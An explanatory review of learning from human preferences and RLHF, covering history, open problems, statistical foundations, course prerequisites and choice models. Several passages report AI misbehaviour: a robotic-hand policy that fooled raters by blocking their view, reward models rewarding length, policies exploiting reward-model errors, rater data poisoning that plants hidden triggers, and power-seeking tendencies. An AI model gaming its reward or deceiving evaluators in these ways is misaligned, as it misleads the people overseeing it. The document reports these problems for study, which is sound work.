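# Machine learning from human preferences: the background it requires and the problems it has not solved

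## What the field studies and how it took shape

Machine learning from human preferences infers what people want from their choices, rankings and ratings, and uses the result to train or steer a system. Modern chatbots are its best-known products. The raw data can be a comparison between two answers. In one record from PRISM, a public dataset, a user asks two language models who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL answers "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and advises the user to check a recent source. A person then decides which answer is better. PRISM covers 21 language models and 1,500 participants in 75 countries. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, uses this exchange as its running example.

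When a person picks the better of two answers that differ in accuracy, length and caution, that single choice doesn't show which of these differences mattered. Thousands of choices over many questions can show this, at least in part. The field studies how to collect such choices, what to infer from them, and how to use those inferences to train a system.

### From one choice to a trained system

The designers of a preference-learning system first decide which prompts people see, which answers appear side by side, and whether people reply with a pairwise comparison (a judgement of which of two options is better), a ranking or a rating. Asking people for their preferences in this way is called elicitation. The choice of question matters because people's time costs money, and the system learns almost nothing from a comparison that everybody would decide the same way.

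The people who answer are called raters, and their judgements, together with the options they saw, are called preference data. The choice of raters matters. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) reports that about half of the raters for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 language model, were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, and about half were between 25 and 34 years old. It also reports that OpenAI selected raters for agreement with its own researchers. Across three large projects, raters agreed with one another or with the researchers in only 63% to 77% of cases.

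A system that learns from people's choices has to infer utilities, which are numbers for how much a person values each option, because nobody can observe them. To do this, it needs a choice model, a formula that turns utilities into the probability of choosing each option. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probabilities depend only on the difference between two options' utilities. If the utilities are equal, each option has a 50% chance of being chosen. An option whose utility is one point higher has about a 73% chance, and one whose utility is three points higher has about a 95% chance.

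Estimation uses the formula in reverse to find the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For language models, those scores come from a reward model, which is trained on preference data to score a system's outputs. Developers typically take a pretrained language model and replace its last layer with one that produces a single number. The purpose of the reward model is to score answers that no rater has read. If the accurate answers in the data also tend to be long, however, it may learn to reward length. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists this problem among the method's limitations, noting that current approaches often pick up correlates of human feedback and miss its causes.

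The system being trained is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to each possible output for a given input. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable, while a penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

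Evaluation also often uses pairs, with two systems answering the same prompt and a person or a strong language model picking the better answer. Casper and colleagues argue that any such test will share the failures of training, because human approval supplies both the training signal and the grade. Raters who overlook a confident error when they produce the data will probably overlook it again when they grade the result.

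### Why comparisons

Developers ask for comparisons because no one has a formula for a helpful or tactful answer, as a programmer has for a win at chess. A system trained on a rough substitute, such as the number of polite words, may maximize that instead. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), a Stanford textbook by Sang Truong, Andreas Haupt and Sanmi Koyejo, is built on learning the goal from feedback.

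Another way around the problem is to have people write example answers for the system to imitate. Such answers are expensive, as Liu and colleagues point out, and qualities like tone or creativity have no single correct example. Most people also find it easier to judge which of two condolence letters is kinder than to write a good one.

People can compare two items without using a numerical scale, which different raters may use differently. In *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*, the statistician Ralph Bradley (1953) observed that some tasters spread their scores over the whole scale while others use only a segment of it. He also quoted two researchers, Harrison and Elder, who called a numerical scale without several fixed standards a "rubber yardstick". They had repeatedly seen a wide gap between two samples' scores shrink when a third, better sample was added.

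Comparing two options loses information because it doesn't record how strongly the rater prefers one to the other. In an example from Casper and colleagues, a rater always values option A at 1. Option B is worth 10, but the rater notices this only 40% of the time and otherwise values it at 0. The rater therefore chooses A in 60% of comparisons, even though their average valuation of B is four times as high. A system that learns from these comparisons will prefer A.

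The same ideas apply outside language. In a recommender system, the options are films or products, the preference data are purchases, ratings and clicks, and the policy selects what a customer sees next. In robotics, people compare movements of a machine. The same difficulties also arise. Casper and colleagues recount a case in which raters watched flat images of a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object in three dimensions. The raters could not tell whether the hand was moving toward the object or only in front of it, and the policy learned to put the hand in their line of sight. The field also borders on interactive machine learning, in which people repeatedly correct a model while it learns.

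### A formula with several inventors

The choice model draws on ideas from Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), which set out to measure qualities for which no ruler exists, such as the excellence of handwriting or of children's drawings. Thurstone based his measurements on the fact that the same observer judges the same pair differently on different occasions. The distance between two specimens on his scale is zero when judgments split evenly and grows as observers more consistently prefer one of them. To convert proportions into distances, he assumed that the perceived quality of each specimen varies around a typical value in a bell-shaped distribution. He called the resulting scale "at best an artificial construct", and the same caution applies to the scores of a modern reward model.

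Ernst Zermelo, a German mathematician, came to the problem from chess. When every player meets every other equally often, organisers can rank players by games won, as Zermelo, in *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory*, explains at the outset. He wanted a method for tournaments without that balance. His model gives each player a strength and sets the chance of a win at the player's share of the two strengths combined, so that a player of strength 3 beats a player of strength 1 in three games out of four. He then searched for the strengths that make the actual results most probable. The statistician Mark Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, recognises this as maximum likelihood estimation, then in its infancy and now the standard way to fit such models. Zermelo tried it on the New York tournament of 1924, and the winner, Emanuel Lasker, later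 sent him an appreciative letter. (Glickman dates the paper to 1928; most others cite it as 1929.)

Few statisticians noticed the paper. David and Edwards (2001), in *The Evaluation of Tournament Outcomes*, credit the mathematicians John Moon and Leo Moser with bringing it to the profession's attention in the mid-1960s, though Glickman found one citation from 1955. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had published the same formula in 1952, and it became known by their names.

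The closing chapter of the Stanford textbook wrongly says that the Bradley-Terry model was "introduced in 1952 for ranking chess players". The 1952 paper is titled "Rank Analysis of Incomplete Block Designs", and an incomplete block design is an experiment in which each sitting covers only some of the items under test. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, traced his interest to sensory testing and named Zermelo as apparently the first to propose the model, for chess. Tasters tire quickly, so a sitting of two samples suits them. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* quotes a sentence from the 1952 paper that refers to "experimental treatments"; the quoting author added the chess players in brackets. A later source of the association with chess is Arpad Elo's rating system, which uses the same formula. American chess adopted it in the early 1960s, and the World Chess Federation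 followed about a decade later.

Bradley and Terry used roast pork as their example. Two judges tasted meat from hogs on three diets, and each compared every pair of diets five times. The first judge chose the first diet in one of ten comparisons, and the second judge chose it in seven. When the judges' results are combined, the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 of their 20 comparisons, which looks like near indifference. Bradley attributed the differences in the data to disagreement between the judges. Anyone who pools ratings from many people into one score risks hiding such disagreement on a larger scale.

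The Stanford textbook also counts Luce's choice axiom of 1959 and McFadden's work of 1974 among the field's foundations. Luce's axiom holds that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever else is on offer. McFadden brought choice models of this family into econometrics. Around the turn of the century, computer scientists took up preferences as a learning problem in its own right. Johannes Fürnkranz and Eyke Hüllermeier proposed a way to learn rankings from pairwise preferences in 2003 and edited the book *Preference Learning* in 2010. Separate work in the same decade applied human feedback to recommendation and to reinforcement learning.

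The present method dates from 2017. Casper and colleagues credit a paper that year by Christiano and others, which applied the method to control tasks, with popularizing standard RLHF and drawing the attention of deep reinforcement learning researchers to human feedback. In 2022, InstructGPT set the sequence that Liu and colleagues treat as typical for language models: imitate human-written answers, fit a reward model to comparisons, then optimize the policy. By autumn 2026 the subject had a graduate course, Stanford's *CS329H Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2026), which assumes knowledge of probability, linear algebra and machine learning and describes the subject as "assembled from six fields that rarely talk".

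### Three lists of open problems

Researchers have drawn up several lists of the field's unsolved problems. The one Casper and colleagues published in July 2023 is now partly dated. They call 13 of its 23 problems tractable and the other 10 fundamental, which means that overcoming those 10 would take a method that is no longer RLHF. By their definition RLHF always includes a reward model, so DPO already falls outside it. Other departures have since become common. Liu and colleagues devote much of their 2026 survey to DPO, AI feedback (judgements made by an AI model in place of a human rater) and verifiable rewards, which a program computes, for instance by checking a mathematical answer. The label "fundamental" therefore applies only to RLHF as it stood in 2023. Some of the ten problems disappear for some tasks under a different method, but others remain, since DPO, for example, still assumes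 that a single hidden score explains everybody's choices.

The Stanford textbook ends with five research directions. Liu and colleagues discuss four statistical challenges and four broader open problems. The table lists the main entries side by side.

| Open problem | Casper and colleagues | Stanford | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score for people who disagree | yes | yes | yes |
| Policies that exploit errors in the reward model | yes | yes | yes |
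| Use beyond the situations in the data | yes | yes | yes |
| Tasks that people judge badly | yes | yes | no |
| Feedback richer than a comparison | yes | yes | no |
| Which comparisons to buy with a limited budget | yes | no | yes |
| Raters who sabotage the data | yes | no | no |
| Written principles alongside examples | no | yes | no |
| Privacy of raters and users | no | no | yes |
| Error bars on learned scores | no | no | yes |

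All three lists include disagreement between people, but they differ on what to do about it. Casper and colleagues object that current methods treat disagreement as noise, so the majority wins. Truong, Haupt and Koyejo propose models that find clusters of people with similar preferences. Liu and colleagues ask which preferences researchers are trying to estimate: the average, a subgroup's, each individual's, or some robust compromise. Their question has to come first, because a better clustering method is of little use to a developer who has not decided whether the clusters should get different systems or share one.

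The second and third rows of the table are linked. Training moves a policy toward outputs that the reward model scores highly, which are often unlike any that raters judged, and the scores are least reliable for such outputs. Casper and colleagues report that in early experiments without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, language models often ended up producing nonsense. High accuracy on held-out comparisons does not prevent this problem, because those comparisons come from the old distribution of answers.

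The gaps in the lists partly reflect who wrote them. Only Casper and colleagues, who write about safety, worry that a malicious rater could plant a hidden trigger by rewarding harmful behaviour whenever a certain phrase appears, though they admit that nobody knows how feasible this is. Only they list trained policies' tendency to seek power and the loss of variety in a model's outputs after reinforcement learning. Only the Stanford authors ask how to reconcile learning from examples with learning from written principles, and whether users should have recourse when they disagree with a system's recommendation.

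Liu and colleagues, the statisticians, do not treat scalable oversight (the search for methods that help people supervise work they could not judge well unaided) as a separate topic. This omission is more surprising, because their whole framework assumes that a rater's choice carries information about quality. They add privacy, since preference data can expose the people who supplied it, and the question of how far to trust an estimated score. Classical theory gives confidence intervals for a fixed set of items, such as Zermelo's chess players. But a language model produces new answers to every prompt, its developers choose later comparisons based on earlier ones, and its raters differ from one another. Liu and colleagues consider finding intervals that stay valid under all of these conditions largely an open problem.

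## The probability, statistics and machine learning a newcomer needs

Most work on learning from preferences uses first-year university mathematics and a few ideas from statistics and machine learning. One small example introduces nearly all of these ideas. Two chatbots, A and B, answer the same 40 prompts. For each prompt, a different rater picks the better answer, and A wins 30 times.

### Probability

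The share of wins, 0.75, is an estimate of the probability that a rater will prefer A. That probability may depend on the prompt. Suppose 20 of the prompts asked for computer code and 20 for letters, and A won 18 of the coding comparisons and 12 of the letter comparisons. The probability of preferring A is then about 0.9 given a coding prompt and 0.6 given a letter prompt. These are conditional probabilities, meaning probabilities that hold under a stated condition. Language models and reward models both use them, since the quality of an answer depends on the question. A claim that A is better than B is incomplete unless it specifies the prompts and the raters.

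A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, while a score can take any value, so the two need a conversion. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, here 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here 1.10. They are 0 for an even chance and have no upper or lower limit. The logistic function turns log-odds d back into a probability:

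σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

In the Bradley-Terry model, d is the difference between two options' scores, so A's score is 1.10 higher than B's. The next section derives the formula from assumptions about how people choose. The curve is steep in the middle and flattens toward the ends. Raising d from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points to the probability, while raising it from 3 to 4 adds only 3 points.

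Statisticians call such unobserved scores latent variables. Comparisons determine only the differences between them. Scores of 1.10 and 0 fit the 40 choices as well as scores of 101.10 and 100, so the modeler must choose a zero point. Stanford's *The Bradley-Terry model* (2016), a lecture from an introductory statistics course, ranks basketball teams and gives the Warriors a score of 0. Every other team's score is then its log-odds of beating the Warriors. A reward model's score for a single answer is likewise uninformative without another answer's score to compare it with.

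Different explanations can also produce the same data. Every rater might choose A three times out of four, or three-quarters of raters might always prefer A while the rest always prefer B. If each rater answers only once, both explanations predict A to win about 30 of 40 comparisons, and more data of the same kind will not distinguish them. The difference matters to a developer because, under the second explanation, a quarter of users would be better off with B.

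Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hidden cause after an observation. One multiplies the probability of each possible cause before the observation by the probability of the observation given that cause, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose that 90% of raters read carefully and 10% click at random. On a test question with an obvious answer, careful raters are right 95% of the time and random clickers 50%. If a rater gets it wrong, random clicking has a weight of 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.050 and careful reading a weight of 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045. The probability that this rater clicks at random is therefore 0.050 / 0.095, or 53%, and a second wrong answer raises it to 92%. A developer who dismissed raters after one mistake would lose almost as many careful raters as random clickers.

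### Statistics

The likelihood is the probability of the recorded data, treated as a function of the unknown quantity. If A wins each comparison with probability p, independently of the others, then a particular sequence of 30 wins and 10 losses has probability p^30 × (1 − p)^10. The sequence is about 187 times as probable with p = 0.75 as with p = 0.5, and about 7 times as probable as with p = 0.6. The value p = 0.75 makes the sequence most probable, so it is the maximum likelihood estimate. Researchers normally work with the logarithm of the likelihood, because a computer rounds the product of thousands of small probabilities to zero.

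Maximum likelihood fails when the data are few and one-sided. If A wins 4 comparisons out of 4, the likelihood keeps rising as p approaches 1, and the estimated log-odds are infinite. Researchers can avoid this by using Bayes' rule. They start with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each score is before the data come in, and multiply it by the likelihood to get a posterior distribution. Stanford's lecture slides on learning use a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 as the prior for each score. With that prior, the most probable difference between the two scores after 4 wins in 4 is 1.48, which gives A about an 81% chance of winning the next comparison. After 30 wins in 40 it is 1.03, close to the maximum likelihood value of 1.10, because the prior counts for less as data accumulate. L2 regularization, a common technique in machine learning, subtracts a penalty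 on squared scores from the log-likelihood. According to the slides, it gives the same answer as this prior.

A second batch of 40 comparisons would probably not produce exactly 30 wins. The standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies between such batches. We can calculate it from the Fisher information, which measures how much an observation narrows the uncertainty about a parameter. One comparison carries p(1 − p) units of information about the log-odds, which is 0.1875 at p = 0.75. Forty comparisons carry 7.5 units, and the standard error is one divided by the square root of that total, or 0.37.

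A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, here from 0.38 to 1.81 in log-odds. The logistic function converts those ends into probabilities of 0.59 and 0.86. Over many repetitions, about 95% of the intervals this method produces contain the true value. So the 40 comparisons are good evidence that raters prefer A, but they don't show whether its majority is modest or overwhelming. With 300 wins in 400, the interval runs from 0.71 to 0.79. Ten times as many comparisons make it only about a third as wide, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons.

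The information a comparison gives about the difference between two chatbots' scores peaks at 0.25, when the winning probability p is 0.5, and drops to 0.0475 at p = 0.95. A researcher who wants a standard error of 0.37 for that difference needs 30 comparisons if the chatbots are evenly matched and about 158 if one of them wins 95% of the time. Methods for choosing which comparisons to collect use this fact. The winning probability itself, however, is easier to estimate precisely when one chatbot wins much more often, so the best allocation of raters depends on whether the researcher needs scores or winning probabilities.

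Real problems have more than two options. The Stanford lecture estimates scores for 30 basketball teams from the 1,230 games of a season. A count of wins would mislead, as in the unbalanced tournaments that Zermelo studied. The lecture also adds a parameter for home advantage. A model of preference data needs a similar term if raters tend to favour whichever answer they see first. Suppose that A appeared first in 20 of the comparisons and won 17 of them, then appeared second in the other 20 and won 13. The log-odds of A winning are 1.73 and 0.62. Their midpoint, 1.18, estimates the difference in quality, and half the distance between them, 0.56, estimates the advantage of coming first. If A had always come first, it would be impossible to separate the difference in quality from the effect of order.

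Every team's score is measured relative to the Warriors, so an error in judging the Warriors shifts all the other scores together and cancels when one compares two of the other teams. A reader who only checks whether two teams' error bars overlap can therefore miss a real difference. The lecture shows how to calculate the variance of the difference between two scores, which is the sum of their variances (squared standard errors) minus twice their covariance, the part of the error that the scores share. It also warns that the resulting interval assumes the Bradley-Terry model is correct. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys the theory for cases in which the number of options grows with the number of comparisons.

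#### When comparisons are not independent

All of these calculations assume that the comparisons are independent. They would not be if the 400 comparisons came from 10 raters who made 40 each. A rater who likes long answers will show that preference repeatedly, so their later choices add less information than their first few. Survey statisticians measure the similarity among a rater's choices with a correlation r. It is 0 if one rater's choices resemble each other no more than they resemble other people's, and 1 if each rater always gives the same answer. Even an r of 0.1 means that the raters' personal rates of choosing A vary around 0.75 with a standard deviation of about 0.14.

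PlasmoGenEpi's *The Design Effect*, a tutorial about surveys that sample people within sites, gives the correction. One divides the number of observations by

design effect = 1 + (n − 1) × r

where n is the number of observations per site or, here, per rater. With n = 40 and r = 0.1 the design effect is 4.9, and the 400 comparisons are worth about 82 independent ones. The interval for the preference probability widens from 0.71–0.79 to about 0.65–0.83.

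Extra comparisons from the same raters add little information. If the 10 raters made 400 comparisons each, the resulting 4,000 would be worth about 98 independent ones, and no number of further comparisons from them could raise that above 100. One hundred raters who make four comparisons each provide the equivalent of about 308. New raters cost money to recruit and instruct, so a project has to weigh that expense against the information they add. Comparisons that share a prompt can also depend on one another, in which case the number of prompts limits the information in the same way.

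Ignoring dependence between comparisons affects decisions as well as reports. Stanford's textbook chapter *Action* describes Thompson sampling, in which a system draws one plausible set of preferences from the posterior distribution and acts as if it were true. The system tries different options while the posterior is wide and settles on one as it narrows. According to the chapter, an overconfident posterior ends this experimentation too early. Treating 400 correlated comparisons as independent makes the posterior overconfident in this way.

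### Machine learning

Unlike a basketball team, an answer that a chatbot has just written has no record of wins. A reward model has to estimate the answer's score from its text, and machine learning is used to train the model to do this.

Training a model means changing its parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits the data. For comparisons, the usual loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the choice the rater actually made. On the 40 comparisons, a model that always gives A a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. One that always gives 0.75 has a loss of 0.56, the lowest possible for a constant prediction. One that always gives 0.99 has a loss of 1.16, worse than the model that always gives 0.5. The last two models both predict A every time and are right in 75% of cases, so accuracy alone does not show that the last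 one is overconfident.

Gradient descent reduces the loss in steps. The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and each step moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. Stanford's slides show that for Bradley-Terry scores, the calculation uses residuals, each of which is the actual result minus the predicted probability. If A won 0.75 of its comparisons with B and their scores start equal, the model predicts 0.5 and the average residual is 0.25. With a step size of 2, the difference between the scores goes from 0 to 0.50, then 0.76, then 0.89, and gradually approaches 1.10. Stochastic gradient descent computes each step from a few comparisons instead of all of them, which makes it practical for large models. The Elo chess rating is a version that uses one game at a time. The winner gains more points the less probable the win was, and the loser loses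 the same number.

#### Neural networks as feature maps

A neural network passes its input through many layers of simple calculations. For preference learning, a newcomer can think of all but the last layer as a feature map, which turns a prompt and an answer into a long list of numbers. The list has 768 entries for the smallest GPT-2 model and 12,288 for GPT-3, according to Liu and colleagues. In the simplest reward model, the score is a weighted sum of these features, so the difference between two scores is the same weighted sum of the differences in features. Finding the weights is then a logistic regression, a standard method for outcomes with two possible values.

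A reward model with two features, accuracy and length, can learn to reward length. Suppose that A's answers are accurate where B's are wrong, and also 100 words longer. Weights of 0.8 for accuracy and 0.3 per hundred words give A an advantage of 1.10. So do weights of 0 for accuracy and 1.10 per hundred words. Both models fit the 40 comparisons equally well, but the second scores longer answers higher whether or not they are accurate. Only comparisons in which the accurate answer is shorter can distinguish the two models. More comparisons between A and B will not help if their answers always differ in the same way.

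The features of a language model have no such labels, which makes this kind of confusion hard to spot. Developers also usually train all the layers together with the final weights, so the features change as the model learns. The standard errors above assume fixed features, so they do not directly apply.

#### Held-out data and distribution shift

A model with thousands of weights can reproduce 40 choices perfectly, accidents included, and still predict the next choice badly, which is called overfitting. Researchers detect it by testing the model on data held out from training. Stanford's slides recommend training on a random 80% of the comparisons and testing on the other 20%. Splitting by comparison rather than by item makes sense for basketball, because a team absent from the training data would have no score.

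A random split is less suitable for a reward model, which must score new answers to new prompts. Comparisons from the same rater, or about the same prompt, end up in both the training and test sets, which makes the test easier than the real task. Holding out whole prompts and whole raters gives a better estimate of how well the model will do after release.

Test accuracy also has a ceiling. If raters prefer A 75% of the time, even a model that predicts this probability exactly will be wrong in a quarter of the comparisons. The slides therefore suggest also checking calibration, which means checking whether events with a predicted probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time. In a demonstration with 50 simulated answers and 200 comparisons, three estimation methods all recover scores that correlate with the true ones, despite 10% noise in the labels. This confirms that the methods work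 when their assumptions hold, but the simulated utilities are a weighted sum of eight known features, and people's utilities may not have that form.

Held-out comparisons cannot reveal a distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the data and those in which the system is used. Half of the 40 prompts were requests for code. Suppose that users of the released product instead send four requests for letters for every request for code. A's expected share of wins then falls from 0.75 to 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66. This shift is easy to correct by reweighting the data, which contain both kinds of prompt. Reweighting cannot correct for a shift to medical questions, because the data contain none.

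#### Policy, reward and KL divergence

A service could answer every prompt by passing on A's reply half the time and B's the other half. Its policy, written as two probabilities, would be (0.5, 0.5). The reward is the number that training is meant to raise. If A's replies get a reward of 1.10 and B's get 0, the average reward is 0.55 under this policy and 0.99 under a policy of (0.9, 0.1).

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved. For each option, one takes the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, and then averages these logarithms with the new probabilities as weights:

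D(new, old) = 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.37

Divergence is measured in nats, short for "natural logarithm". An unchanged policy has a divergence of 0, and one that moves from (0.5, 0.5) to always passing on A's replies has a divergence of 0.69. The order of the two policies matters. For a move from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1), D(new, old) is 0.37 and D(old, new) is 0.51. If the old policy never used A, any use of A by the new one would make D(new, old) infinite. The penalty that keeps an RLHF policy close to its starting point is a multiple of D(new, old).

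A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The divergences at each token therefore add up over the answer. An average divergence of 0.01 nats per token, too small to notice in any one word, adds up to 2 nats over 200 tokens.

Reinforcement learning generally deals with chains of actions, each of which changes the situation for the next. Liu and colleagues note that many RLHF methods use a simpler setting, the contextual bandit, in which every prompt is independent and the whole answer counts as one action. The table follows their translation of the vocabulary for statisticians.

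| Term in RLHF | Statistical equivalent |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Covariate |
| Answer | Structured outcome drawn from a conditional distribution |
| Preference label | Noisy comparison that reflects a latent utility |
| Reward model | Latent scoring function |
| KL penalty | Regularization toward a reference policy |

### What courses and books require

Stanford's CS329H requires machine learning, probability and statistics, linear algebra and calculus, and proficiency in Python. In *Introduction*, an undated slide deck for the course, Koyejo lists the machine learning concepts students should be comfortable with: training and test sets, model fitting, function classes and loss functions. They do not need to know choice models or experimental design beforehand. The autumn 2026 schedule introduces choice models in the second of 18 sessions and Fisher information in the seventh.

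Other courses expect different preparation. UMass Amherst's *CS 690S* (2026), a course on AI alignment, has no formal prerequisites but strongly recommends graduate-level machine learning and some familiarity with reinforcement learning. *CS 594* (2025), on the theory of RLHF, is the most mathematical of these courses. Its prerequisites include concentration inequalities, which bound how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value, and some measure theory, the rigorous basis of probability. Students need that mathematics to prove how fast an algorithm learns, but not to train a reward model or put error bars on its test results.

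The textbook by Truong, Haupt and Koyejo assumes knowledge of basic statistics, linear algebra and machine learning. Stanford's introduction to the book recommends four others to read with it. *Learning from Data* by Abu-Mostafa, Magdon-Ismail and Lin is the easiest of the four, and explains why a model that fits its training data may fail on new data. Bishop's *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* covers Bayesian methods and logistic regression. Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* provides the background in reinforcement learning. Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* prepares readers for the chapter on combining many people's preferences.

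Nathan Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) is the most practical of the books. Lambert, a researcher who has built RLHF teams and open models, wrote it for readers with entry-level experience of language models, reinforcement learning and machine learning. He calls it a quick book for getting started, not a comprehensive textbook. He advises reading several papers on each topic, because published results in the field are often noisy and hard to reproduce.

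| Course or book | Treatment of choice models | Treatment of studies with people |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford, CS329H | Several sessions | No session |
| UMass Amherst, spring 2026 | One session | No session |
| *CS 594* | Mainly through algorithms that learn from comparisons | A listed topic, but no session |
| Stanford, textbook | First chapter | No chapter |
| Lambert | A chapter on the nature of preferences | A chapter on collecting preference data |

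### What the lists leave out

None of these courses and books expects a newcomer to know survey design, experiments with people or choice theory. Most of them teach choice theory, so not knowing it beforehand does little harm. A newcomer could more easily miss the other two subjects altogether, although UMass Amherst's *Computer Science 690S* (2026), the catalogue entry for the autumn version of the alignment course, lists "best practices for human studies" among its topics. CS329H requires students to submit an analysis plan before they run their experiments, a good habit from the experimental sciences. Such a plan limits how freely researchers can reinterpret their results, but it doesn't correct a badly worded question.

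Someone who tests a new training algorithm on a public dataset can manage with the standard prerequisites, provided they check who the raters were and how many comparisons each one made. Anyone who collects new comparisons needs survey design, which covers whom to ask, how to word the question and how many people to recruit. The calculation that reduced 400 comparisons to 82 comes from survey design.

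To show that a new interface produces better judgements, or that a system helps its users, researchers need an experiment that randomly assigns people to use it or to join a comparison group. They need choice theory when raters choose among more than two options. They also need it to treat a learned score as a measure of how well off people are, because a score that fits people's choices well may not measure their welfare.

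### An order of study

Readers who know machine learning are already familiar with loss functions and gradient descent, so they should start with uncertainty. The short Stanford lecture on basketball teams covers likelihood, Fisher information and confidence intervals. Next comes the textbook, whose suggested path for people with a deep background in machine learning lists chapters 2 to 4, although the same page includes chapter 1 in every path. These readers should include chapter 1 because it sets out the assumptions about human choice that their other courses leave out. They can then read Lambert on reward models and overoptimization, followed by the textbook's chapters on aggregation and on whose preferences count. Before designing a large study, they would benefit from collecting a few hundred comparisons from ten or twenty people and estimating the correlation within raters.

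For a statistician or economist, the unfamiliar part is the language model. The survey by Liu and colleagues is a good place to start, and it comes with code for the whole process from comparisons to a trained policy. Lambert's chapters on reward modeling, reinforcement learning and direct alignment (the family of methods that includes DPO) then cover the engineering. The textbook suggests that readers who know discrete choice skim chapter 1 and study chapters 2 and 4. They would also benefit from chapter 3, on choosing questions, where their training in experimental design applies most directly. Readers who want the current theory of the Bradley-Terry model can then turn to Fang and colleagues.

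The textbook has no path for researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computer systems. They often know how to run a study but lack the mathematics. They could begin by reproducing the 30-of-40 example in a spreadsheet, then read *Learning from Data* and the textbook's first chapter. Fitting a logistic regression to comparisons from one of their own studies would be good practice, and Lambert's chapter on preference data will cover familiar material. They can turn early to the textbook's chapters on aggregation and on whose preferences count. Stanford's *Teaching Materials* include problem sets for the textbook's first four chapters, but not for these two.

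Stanford's course on human-centered language models (2026) is a useful guide to what to study next. In its autumn schedule, lectures on human-AI interaction and how to evaluate it follow a lecture on learning from human preferences. The course's undated introductory lecture recommends only a prior course in language processing. HCI researchers can leave reinforcement learning algorithms until last, because they can design a good comparison task and analyse its results without them.

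## Models of how people choose

Random utility models explain why, as Thurstone noted, the same person may judge the same pair differently on different occasions. They split the perceived value of an option into a fixed utility and a random error that changes each time. The person chooses whichever option has the higher perceived value. The Bradley-Terry model follows from one assumption about how the errors are distributed.

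### From random errors to a formula

The assumption is that the errors are independent and have a Gumbel distribution, an asymmetric bell curve with a longer tail on the right. Such an error is below x with probability exp(−e^(−x)). Let options A and B have utilities v_A and v_B, and write a for e^(v_A) and b for e^(v_B). B's perceived value is then below x with probability exp(−b e^(−x)), and A's perceived value has the density a e^(−x) exp(−a e^(−x)) at x. The person chooses A when B's value falls below A's, so one multiplies the two expressions and integrates over every x:

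P(A over B) = ∫ a e^(−x) exp(−(a + b) e^(−x)) dx = a / (a + b)

If the expression began with a + b instead of a, it would be a Gumbel density and integrate to 1, so the integral is a / (a + b). Dividing the top and bottom by a gives σ(v_A − v_B), the logistic function of the difference in utilities. The difference between two independent Gumbel errors therefore has a logistic distribution.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than twenty derivations of the model. One assumes that a sensation results from many small stimuli. If people respond to the average stimulus, the errors are approximately normal, which gives Thurstone's model; if they respond to the strongest, the result is the Bradley-Terry model. Nobody knows which assumption better describes how people compare two chatbot answers, so researchers usually choose the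 more convenient model.

The choice between the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models rarely matters much, since the two fitted models are usually very similar, as Hamilton and colleagues note. If both predict a 75% preference at a score difference of 1.10, both also predict 73% at a difference of 1. They diverge only when the difference is large. At a difference of 5, the weaker option wins about once in 149 comparisons under Bradley-Terry and about once in 930 under Thurstone's model. A rater's mistake in such a comparison therefore distorts the scores more under Thurstone's model.

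Both models also assume that the errors vary equally for every pair. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) apply this assumption to reward models in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. They assume that each answer has one true value and that each rater adds a personal bias and then chooses consistently, so the randomness comes from which rater compares the answers. The differences in bias must then have the same distribution for a request for a poem as for an arithmetic question, which is hard to believe.

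Simulation results differ on how much harm it does to make a wrong assumption about the errors. In *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026), an estimator that assumes no particular shape for the error distribution had less bias than a Bradley-Terry fit when the errors were not logistic, but in most cases had more bias when they were. *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) reports that results on three artificial two-dimensional problems were fairly robust to assuming the wrong shape or size for the errors.

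### Several options and unequal raters

The derivation extends to any number of options. If every option has an independent Gumbel error, the probability of choosing A from a set is A's strength divided by the sum of the strengths of all the options in the set. This is Luce's choice model. The Plackett-Luce model produces a ranking by applying Luce's model repeatedly, first to the full set to pick the top option, then to the remaining options to pick the next, and so on. With strengths of 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, the ranking A, B, C has probability 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3, and the reverse ranking has probability 1/6 × 2/5 = 1/15.

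Raters differ in how carefully they read, and a reliability parameter λ for each rater can represent this:

P(A over B) = σ(λ(v_A − v_B))

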